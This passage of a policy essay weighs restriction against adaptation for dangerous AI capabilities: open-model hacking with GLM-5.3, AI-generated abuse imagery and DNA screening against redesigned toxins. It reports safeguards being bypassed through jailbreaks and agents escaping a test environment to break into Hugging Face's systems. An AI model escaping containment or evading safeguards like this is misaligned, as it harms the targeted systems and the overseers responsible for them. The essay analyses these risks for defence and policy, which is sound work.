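Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI and AISI both found it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. Hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy it was to get past its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

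Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a weaker model can matter more if criminals can run it privately. Cybercrime involves many tasks besides building exploits, such as moving through a network after breaking in. A privately run AI agent could help with most of them without any provider seeing what it was doing. This is a good reason not to judge the danger by exploit building alone. But Opus 4.6 had built only two crude Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, so a model of similar ability was still a limited threat to well-protected software.

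In late May, Anthropic forecast that models like Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, according to a Chinese summary of its post on exploit tests. An open model came close to matching Mythos Preview about three months later.

### Z.ai holds GLM-5.3 back for two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company had trained the model to find flaws, but the model card reports that hacking ability developed faster than the company expected, especially at the later steps of building an exploit. The card compares GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 and two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

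| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, average progress towards control of one program | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, exploits built in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, exploits built in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

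The three newer models are about equal on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 leads by less than a percentage point. On the other two tests, GLM-5.3 was clearly behind the closed models but far ahead of its predecessor. The ExploitBench score partly measures persistence. noze notes that, depending on the model, between 17% and 64% of the successes came through a different flaw from the one the task intended. This makes the test less precise, but an attacker could use any flaw that works.

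Outside testers reached broadly similar conclusions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed 3 of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed models.

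Axios reports that when Z.ai gave its security partners early access, the company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August.

Two weeks is a very short head start, since Mozilla needed about a month to ship its largest batch of fixes, even with more than 100 contributors and its software already in place. Z.ai may have used the time mainly to strengthen the model's safeguards, and Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't judge what it achieved. The safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, but only the refusal training carries over to a downloaded copy.

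Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests without altering the weights. They used simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and knows its own safeguards better than anyone, so the comparison may favor Claude. The GLM-5.3 result alone is more reliable, because Epoch AI later used the model to build attacks without a single refusal.

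The licence adds one restriction, which requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a safety review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. This applies to the largest cloud companies, but it restricts almost no criminals.

### What it takes to run the model

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version whose weights Z.ai had released by 27 August, has 320 billion. Their sizes determine who can run each one at home.

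The model takes up 1,508 GB uncompressed. A moderately compressed copy takes up 467 GB and needs at least six H100 chips or a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, which costs a little over €10,000. The most severe compression reduces the size to 217 GB but makes the model noticeably worse. None of these versions would fit on a gaming card or a laptop.

Flash can run on a much cheaper machine. jyn puts the hardware at $5,000 to $15,000 and cites a test in which a graphics card costing about $6,000 produced around 20 tokens a second. A Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory, starting at about $9,500, has plenty of room for a compressed copy. An ordinary person with savings could buy either. That puts Flash between stages 4 and 5, since it runs on a home computer, but not one that most people own.

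It is unclear how good Flash is at hacking, because Z.ai's card gives scores only for the full model. jyn guesses that Flash would do about as well as the full model or slightly worse. A smaller model could keep most of the skill at finding flaws and still be much worse at completing an attack.

Cornelißen doubts that home use changes much, because anyone who can afford the hardware could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. But a company can close a $20 account, and it can't cut off a model running on a private machine. Most attackers probably won't use their own machine anyway, because Z.ai rents out GLM-5.3 for $4.40 per million output tokens, about a 28th of the price of Mythos Preview.

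By autumn, Hugging Face was counting about 410,000 downloads of the full model in a month. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so the number of independent holders was probably far lower. But even 1,000 holders would make eradication hopeless, and a ban on hosting the weights would mostly move copies to file-sharing sites, as jyn argues.

### Turning published fixes into attacks

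A security fix can help attackers before it reaches users. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so its fixes appear in the source code before users receive them in an update. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, but someone who understands the code can often work out what flaw each one fixes. Security engineers call the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users the "patch gap".

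Exploiting that gap used to take expertise and a lot of time. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. The model also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish that source code. At the time, Anthropic could still decide who used Mythos Preview.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open model could do the same. Their team at Epoch AI imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever information was public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and let it work for up to 48 hours without help. To succeed, it had to build a web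 page that would read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least about $17,000 for each of the six attacks. A criminal wouldn't need everything a careful research team needs, and would pay for the preparation only once. The first attack could cost much more than $1,000, but a repeat attack would probably cost closer to that amount.

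Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Still, the failed attacks show that some widely used software could withstand the same model at a similar budget.

Mozilla had used a stronger model to repair hundreds of Firefox bugs in April, but six months later an open model could still find a way to attack the browser. Every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw whose fix had been published with a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about the second flaw, and Firefox 159 fixed it on 27 October.

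Blocking by hosting companies was the last control left at stage 4, but none of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked the team. The team described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and ships in the next, an attacker who needs 12 hours to build an exploit from it has up to six and a half days left to use it. With daily updates, the attacker would have at most half a day. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

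Faster updates would be especially useful against attackers with slow hardware. Z.ai's service produces about 90 tokens a second, four and a half times as many as the $6,000 card running Flash. If writing speed limits the attack, work that takes 12 to 48 hours on Z.ai's service would take between two and nine days on that card, even if Flash were as capable as the full model. Weekly updates would defeat the slower of those attempts, but not an attacker who rents faster hardware.

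### Signs of harm and of defensive use

In April 2026, Chmura expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws within months (*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). According to the broadest figures, from VulnCheck, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4% (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026).

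The total number of recorded flaws has doubled, so if attackers exploited about the same share in both years, they exploited at least 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. If AI had only helped defenders list more flaws while attackers carried on as before, the share should have roughly halved. The figures therefore suggest that exploitation grew along with discovery. They don't show that AI caused the growth, and the 2026 total includes more than three months before anyone outside Anthropic's early circle could use Mythos Preview.

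They also provide little evidence about GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for only eleven weeks. Companies often discover an attack long after it happens, and a criminal who runs a private copy leaves no record with a provider. Every exploited flaw also counts equally in the share, whether it affects one obscure program or every hospital in a country.

The individual incidents are also hard to interpret. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported this before Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, so that release can't have caused the attack. The most striking known incident of the summer involved closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they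 could build exploits. Restricting customers' access to a model doesn't prevent accidents during the developer's own tests.

The same incident is the best example of an open model helping defenders. Hugging Face wanted AI to help investigate the break-in, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

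They may both be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can set up an open model during an emergency, but most hospitals don't. Vetted access could also have met Hugging Face's need if OpenAI or Anthropic had approved the company in advance, so its case supports approving more defenders sooner as much as it supports releasing weights.

### Whether the restriction bought useful time

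Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. Anthropic didn't cause all of that delay, because Z.ai had to train its own model anyway. GLM-5.3 might have come out at about the same time even if anyone could have bought access to Mythos Preview in April. It might have come out somewhat earlier if Z.ai could have trained on Mythos Preview's answers, but nobody has shown that this would have helped.

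The restriction probably kept attackers from using Mythos Preview itself during those months. The benefit depends on how well Claude's safeguards would have worked in a general release. If they are as strong as they appeared in Anthropic's tests, a general release with safeguards might have given attackers little while helping many more defenders. If skilled attackers could have bypassed them, the restriction prevented a lot of misuse. Anthropic's tests of simple techniques don't show which is true, because a serious group would have tried more sophisticated ones.

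The time clearly helped Mozilla, which shipped hundreds of repairs in the first month. But 143 days was apparently far too short for the maintainers of the software with flaws in Anthropic's ledger. Money for engineers and quicker ways to install updates would probably have helped them more than another two months of secrecy. Anthropic committed 25 times as much in credits for using its model as it gave in cash to open-source organisations. That made sense while finding flaws was the slowest step, but by the autumn repairing them took longer.

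Because this is a single case, nobody can compare it with an otherwise identical 2026 in which Anthropic released the model to everyone or never built it. Projects with early access also tend to be larger, better funded and more attractive to attackers than those without it, so comparing the two groups' attack rates would be misleading. A single case can still show that something is possible, such as a well-staffed project making good use of a head start of a few weeks.

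Researchers could better test the repairs by running GLM-5.3 against the March and November versions of Firefox, with the same budget for each and no access to later fixes. If the March version were much cheaper to break into, that would be good evidence that the head start made Firefox safer. If the cost were about the same, Mozilla would have removed hundreds of bugs without making much difference to an attacker, who needs only a few.

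## Protection once the model runs on ordinary computers

Exploit building had not quite reached ordinary home computers by late 2026, but two other risky capabilities had reached them years earlier. Image generators can make sexual abuse imagery and fake nudes, and biological design tools can redesign proteins, including toxins. Nobody can recall either kind of model, so governments and companies have tried to protect the people these models could harm.

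### From Stable Diffusion to home use

In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator that people could use only through OpenAI's own service. On 22 August, 138 days later, Stability AI released the weights of a rival, Stable Diffusion. The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was almost the same, but Stable Diffusion went straight to stage 5 because it needed less than 10 GB of graphics memory.

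Stability AI supplied a filter that hid sexual images, but anyone with their own copy of the model could turn it off. In November 2022 the company left explicit images out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. Many users complained and kept the earlier version. Leaving the images out might have made a real difference at the first public release in August, but by November people already had the old model on their computers.

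Users also adapted the model to particular subjects and shared their versions. Some made versions to generate pornography or likenesses of real people, and offenders made versions to generate child sexual abuse imagery.

### Counts of abuse imagery

The best series of figures comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) dates the charity's monitoring of AI to early 2023, a few months after Stable Diffusion came out.

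| Period | Reports containing realistic AI imagery | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,030 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | About 4,590 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The table's report figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). An earlier and apparently broader count by the foundation rose from 51 reports in 2023 to 245 in 2024.

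The total number of AI-generated child sexual abuse images and videos was 8,029 in 2025, only 14% more than in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), but the mix shifted from images to video. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a summary for lawyers, gives 3,443 videos for 2025, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* gives 13 for 2024. Subtracting the videos from the totals shows that still images fell by about a third. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The article puts the 2025 figure at 4,512, slightly lower than the subtraction gives.

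These counts cover only what the foundation found, so they depend partly on how many people report imagery and how hard analysts look. Desmarais (2026), in *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds*, notes that the 2025 material came from user reports and that investigators find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* mentions creators who make large sets depicting the same child, so a few prolific offenders could change the annual total substantially.

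The counts also exclude material that stays on private computers, so they are a poor measure of how many people misuse image generators. They are a reasonable measure of how much material circulates, which most of the countermeasures are meant to reduce.

Children's own reports support this. In Britain, children who worry that a sexual image of them is online can ask for its removal through a free service called Report Remove. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 of images that children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and greater awareness of the service could also explain part of the increase.

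### Removing models and training data

Stability AI had drawn its training data from LAION-5B, a public list of billions of image links. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. This kept the images out of later training and spared the victims some further copying, but it did not change the models people had already downloaded.

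At about the same time Runway, which had helped to develop Stable Diffusion, took version 1.5 off Hugging Face. Other users' copies stayed online.

Payment companies had more influence over Civitai, a large website for sharing adapted image models. In May 2025 the site banned models that depict real people after payment companies objected to its content, but its card processor stopped serving it anyway. The news site 404 Media later found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

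Removal scattered the collection but did not destroy it, so removal counts as impact reduction on the invasion curve. It probably deters casually curious people, but a determined person needs to find only one copy. Nobody has measured how many people give up before finding one.

### Cutting off "nudify" apps

Many people who want fake nudes upload a photograph to a website or app that runs a model for them, often for a fee, instead of installing one themselves. Police, courts and payment companies can act against these "nudify" services. Closing a service cuts off all its customers, even if it uses an open model.

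In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites and estimated that they had 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36m a year. That is at most about 16 cents per visitor each month. An operator who had to pay much more than that to attract each visitor would lose money, so losing cheap advertising or an easy way to take payments could seriously hurt the business. Indicator also found that most of the sites relied on ordinary technology companies for hosting and that many let visitors sign in with a Google account.

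One app, CrushAI, reportedly got about 90% of its visitors from Facebook and Instagram, where it had placed thousands of advertisements. Meta had been removing the advertisements, but the advertiser kept coming back with new accounts. In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind the app.

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten of them had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. That is a respectable result for one city's lawyers, but it is weak evidence that total use fell, because customers could move to the dozens of other sites that Indicator found.

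New sites are also getting easier to build. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that AI agents could help offenders build, update and maintain websites with less technical knowledge. Closing sites one by one will achieve very little if a lawsuit takes a year and a replacement site takes an afternoon. Card networks and advertising platforms can act against many sites at once, so they have a better chance of keeping up.

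A large company is easier to pressure than an anonymous operator. In January 2026, the social network X restricted its AI system Grok after users made it produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people. X could do this because it ran the service itself.

### Laws on images, tools and conduct

The United States passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, and they must now take such images down within 48 hours of a valid request.

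The removal duty has been in force for barely half a year, too short to judge its effect. It also begins only after a victim has found the image, and other people can make many copies in 48 hours. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that platforms facing a short deadline will remove lawful material too, sometimes in response to dishonest requests. The objection is serious because deleting a lawful post is much easier for a platform than defending a decision to keep it. But victims often waited weeks for a reply before the duty took effect, and a weaker duty might not have changed that.

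British regulators rely partly on hash matching, which lets websites automatically block copies of known images by recognising their digital fingerprints, or hashes. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that Ofcom, the regulator, now requires more sites, including pornography services, to use hash matching. This works well against images that circulate for years, but it cannot block a newly generated image until an analyst has seen it and added its hash to the list.

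Britain has also gone further than most countries in targeting the tools. In early 2026 a government minister said that possessing, supplying or modifying AI models "trained or adapted" to generate child sexual abuse imagery would soon be a crime, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. If the police find a private user with such a model, they could prosecute that person without proving which images it had made. The offence does not cover general-purpose image generators, which is sensible because millions of people use them lawfully, but an offender might therefore still have a capable model.

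Testers of new models could commit a crime by accidentally producing an illegal image, so in November 2025 the government proposed a legal defence for developers and designated child protection bodies. Testing under this defence could make future releases safer, but it can't fix older ones.

| Measure | Someone running a private copy | Someone selling a service or sharing images |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the model | No effect | Little effect while other copies remain online |
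| Filters in the software | The user can turn them off | Work only if the operator keeps them on |
| Removing models from websites | Affects only people who have no copy yet | Breaks up collections and makes them harder to find |
| Blocking payments and advertising | No effect | Reduces income and customers |
| Removing or matching images | No effect until someone shares an image | Limits how long and how far an image spreads |
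| Criminal law | Applies if police can find the person | Applies if police can find and reach the person |

The amount of abuse imagery has kept rising as governments have introduced these measures, so it is hard to argue that they have brought the problem under control. The rise doesn't show that the measures are useless, since nobody knows how much imagery would have circulated without them.

### How DNA companies screen orders

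Redesigning a protein doesn't take much computing power either. The largest protein model in the data-filtering experiments described earlier has 3 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up about 6 GB, which fits easily in the memory of a gaming graphics card.

An abusive image can hurt someone as soon as another person shares the file, but the design for a protein toxin is only a string of letters and is harmless until somebody makes the protein. To make the protein, a laboratory usually needs DNA that encodes it, and laboratories commonly order DNA from specialist companies.

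Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how these companies check an order. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. Governments don't organise their lists of dangerous agents by sequence, so an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, maintains a shared sequence database. In 2025 it created a separate consortium to work with outside experts on a list of sequences that every screening system should catch. When the software flags an order, the company can look more closely at what was ordered and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

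Because the check happens at the DNA company, it doesn't matter which AI model the customer used or whether that model had safeguards. The rat-proof nest boxes in the Seychelles had the same advantage.

### The 2025 test of screening software

The screening software that DNA companies use looks for similarity to known threats. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI could rewrite a toxin's sequence enough to make it unrecognisable. He and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, used openly available design software to produce altered versions of known toxins that were meant to keep each protein's function. They then tested whether the screening software would flag the altered sequences.

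Two years later, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science*. They found that existing software couldn't reliably detect the redesigned sequences. According to the journal's news coverage, the team redesigned 72 proteins in more than 70,000 versions, and one of the four screening tools missed over three quarters of them.

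The team told the screening companies before it told the public, as security engineers do with newly discovered software flaws. The companies then updated their tools. According to the same news coverage, the updated tools caught an average of 72% of all the redesigned sequences and 97% of those that computer models rated most likely to work. The second figure matters more, because a sequence that no longer produces a working toxin is much less dangerous.

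The study was done entirely on computers, and nobody made the redesigned toxins. It therefore measured how well screening software recognises designs, and could only estimate how many would have worked. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggests that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it so much that updated software misses it.

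In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same group (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) retested four updated screening tools in a harder exercise. They conclude that the updated software is effective against widely used design tools, but they expect it to become less effective as the design tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. Early versions exist, but none is ready for use. The team has not made its detailed data public and asks researchers to apply for access.

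An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expects that it will be harder to recognise dangerous proteins with no known natural counterpart. Nobody knows yet how well screening would detect them. The tests also covered only software from companies willing to take part, so the results don't apply to suppliers that don't screen.

### Screening rules in 2026

For most of its history, screening in the United States was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the government issued its first guidance in 2010 and companies adopted it as an industry standard. In April 2024, a framework required scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, an executive order instructed agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left the framework's future unclear for a year and a half.

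On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the software and the suppliers. Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

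The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost two and a half years after the order that put the old framework in doubt. Responsible companies could keep screening in the meantime, and many did, but they had to compete with any supplier that saved money by not screening.

According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work in a short time.

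The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, because the government enforces it through federal grants. Several bills in Congress would cover them. One from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, along with audits and realistic tests, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026 scientists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the start of January 2027.

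Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on screening too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to American laboratories. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for suppliers with only local customers.

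*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives some idea of how much remains to be done. Their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers. Reaching 80% would be a large improvement, but the remaining suppliers would pose a disproportionate risk, just as one open release can undo the caution of every other AI developer.

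### What makes protection last

Protection works best when causing the harm requires a step that someone else controls. DNA synthesis is close to such a step, but image generation requires none, because a private user can make and keep an image without dealing with anyone else. Selling images requires a payment company and spreading them widely requires a website, so protection against abusive imagery has to focus on payment companies and websites.

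A benchtop machine lets a laboratory make its own DNA without placing an order, which bypasses any check on orders. The November policy therefore puts the check in the machine, which must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This is feasible while only a few manufacturers make the machines. If many small workshops could make them, a government would have as much trouble supervising the workshops as it has supervising copies of a model.

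Defenders also need to update their protection faster than attackers find ways around it. The defenders in the *Science* study managed this because they found the weakness first. Microsoft first reported it in October 2023, and the public learned of it only in October 2025, after the companies had updated their software. In hacking, by contrast, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks before those fixes had reached users.

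Analysts have almost no hope of keeping up with new abuse images, because they have to look at each one and a home computer can produce another in seconds. Payment and advertising companies don't have this problem, because they can exclude a type of business without recognising each picture it sells.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated screening software. According to the paper, screening could keep the most dangerous material out of most people's reach for many years, but better protein design will gradually undermine this protection. That time is useful mainly if people use it to develop the next generation of screening, and defences that work when screening fails. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural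 pandemic.

All of this costs money every year, with no end date. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on DNA screening. The estimate depends on how likely a deliberate outbreak is and how often screening would prevent one, and nobody knows either figure well. But screening would still pay for itself if the true benefit were only 30% of the estimate.

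A programme with a good return may still not get funded. Suppose a screening programme costs $10m a year. At a discount rate of 5%, running it forever costs $200m in present value, and a five-year grant covers only about $43m. Falling budgets had already undone the campaign against miconia on Maui. NIST's new duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and a future president can revise the whole policy. The Internet Watch Foundation is a charity that depends on members and donors.

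Funding for screening may be more dependable if it comes from suppliers, as long as no competitor can save money by skipping screening. Major American DNA companies have endorsed a law that would cover the entire US market. Customers would then pay for screening through the price of DNA for as long as people bought it. No comparable charge pays for finding and removing abusive images, although payment companies, advertising platforms and hosting firms earn money from traffic to nudify sites.

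## Where AI differs from an invasive species, and what follows for restriction and adaptation

Like an invasive species, a dangerous AI capability can spread from one holder to thousands, but people copy it, rebuild it and defend against it in ways that have no equivalent for pests. The table shows which strategy each difference affects most, and whether that strategy fails earlier or later than it would against an invasive species.

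| Difference from an invasive species | Strategy most affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is almost free, and one copy is enough to start again | Eradication | Fails earlier |
| A stored copy never expires | Eradication | Fails earlier |
| Other developers can build the same capability | Prevention and eradication | Fail earlier |
| Old weights can gain new abilities | Containment | Fails earlier |
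| Better defences make an old capability less dangerous | Protection of targets | Lasts longer |
| Large models need hardware that governments can count | Containment | Lasts longer |
| Developers have to obey the law | Prevention and containment | Last longer |
| Defenders can use the same models | Protection of targets | Lasts longer |

### Why removal fails earlier

Unlike spongy moths, copies of a model don't die out when they are scarce. If investigators deleted 99.9% of 10,000 copies, the remaining ten could replace all the others within days.

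A copy of a model on an unplugged drive is as hard to find as a buried seed, and it can last much longer. The drive will eventually fail, but its owner can move the file to a new one without losing anything. In the earlier example using Fletcher and colleagues' formula, eradicating a weed whose seeds last 20 years was cheaper than containing it if the infestation's radius was below about 160 metres. If the seeds lasted 100 years, that limit would be under 10 metres. If they lasted forever, no infestation would be small enough for eradication to be cheaper. Investigators can delete a copy of a model as soon as they find it, so the comparison applies only to the copies they miss. But they could never be sure that none were left, no matter how many years passed without finding one.

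Even a complete clearance would last only until another developer built the same capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly that can happen. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6m or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computation than GPT-3, so deleting GPT-3 at that point would have achieved almost nothing.

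Stored weights can also become more dangerous as people find better ways to train and use them, which could leave defenders with less time than they expected. Suppose open models are six months behind closed ones, and someone publishes a training method that closed models already use. If the method gives every released model four months' worth of progress, defenders have two months left instead of six.

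### Why other strategies can last longer

In the pest models, an invader does the same damage every year until something removes it. An AI capability, by contrast, is dangerous only if it can beat current defences, and a model that can break into this year's web browser may be useless against the browser of 2028. How fast the danger fades depends on the kind of harm. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a week, although many owners install it late. A vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and distribute. For fake nudes, there is almost nothing to fix, so someone can still use a 2022 model to hurt people in 2026.

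Hardware is easier to control than files. Kembery gives three reasons why governments have concentrated on it: few companies can afford the data centres that leading models need, the amount of computation gives an early hint of a model's abilities, and chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold. This advantage shrinks as models get smaller. Kembery projected in 2024 that by 2029 someone could train the equivalent of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, for about $83.

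Hardware control also works better against misuse that needs a lot of computing power, such as a gang attacking thousands of companies at once. It works less well against someone who wants instructions for making a weapon and a little help with laboratory mistakes, because that takes very little computing power.

Unlike an invasive species, a company that supplies AI will usually obey a government order. Nolan, in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*, describes a US directive in June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Hours later in Beijing, Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to its subscribers and promised to publish the weights the following week. The directive could not restrict those weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that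 export controls can still help after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

A review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw an open model later. Yet according to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

Finally, defenders can use the model for protection, and containing it would limit that use. A government may therefore give up on containing a useful model sooner than it would a pest.

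### The case for restriction

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued for restriction in a 2025 paper. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner disagrees with them, but her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* sets out this line of thinking fairly. On this view, AI is improving at programming and scientific research, and could at some point make it much easier to sabotage a power grid or release a new biological weapon. There are enough terrorist groups that somebody will try. Society can't reliably stop them at present, and one success could kill thousands or even millions of people. The only way to manage the risk is therefore to keep terrorists from getting models with these capabilities.

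Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that people could catastrophically misuse, and building safeguards into the models. These measures target terrorists and other rogue groups. For rival states they propose deterrence instead, with each state ready to sabotage another's bid to dominate the world through AI.

An example with invented figures shows why the number of holders worries supporters of restriction. Suppose 20 groups want to use a capability for a mass attack, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of at least one success that year is 18%. Now suppose open release raises the number of groups to 200, while better defences halve each group's chance. The yearly risk rises to 63%. To keep it at 18%, defences would have to cut each group's chance from 1% to about 0.1%.

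### The case for adaptation

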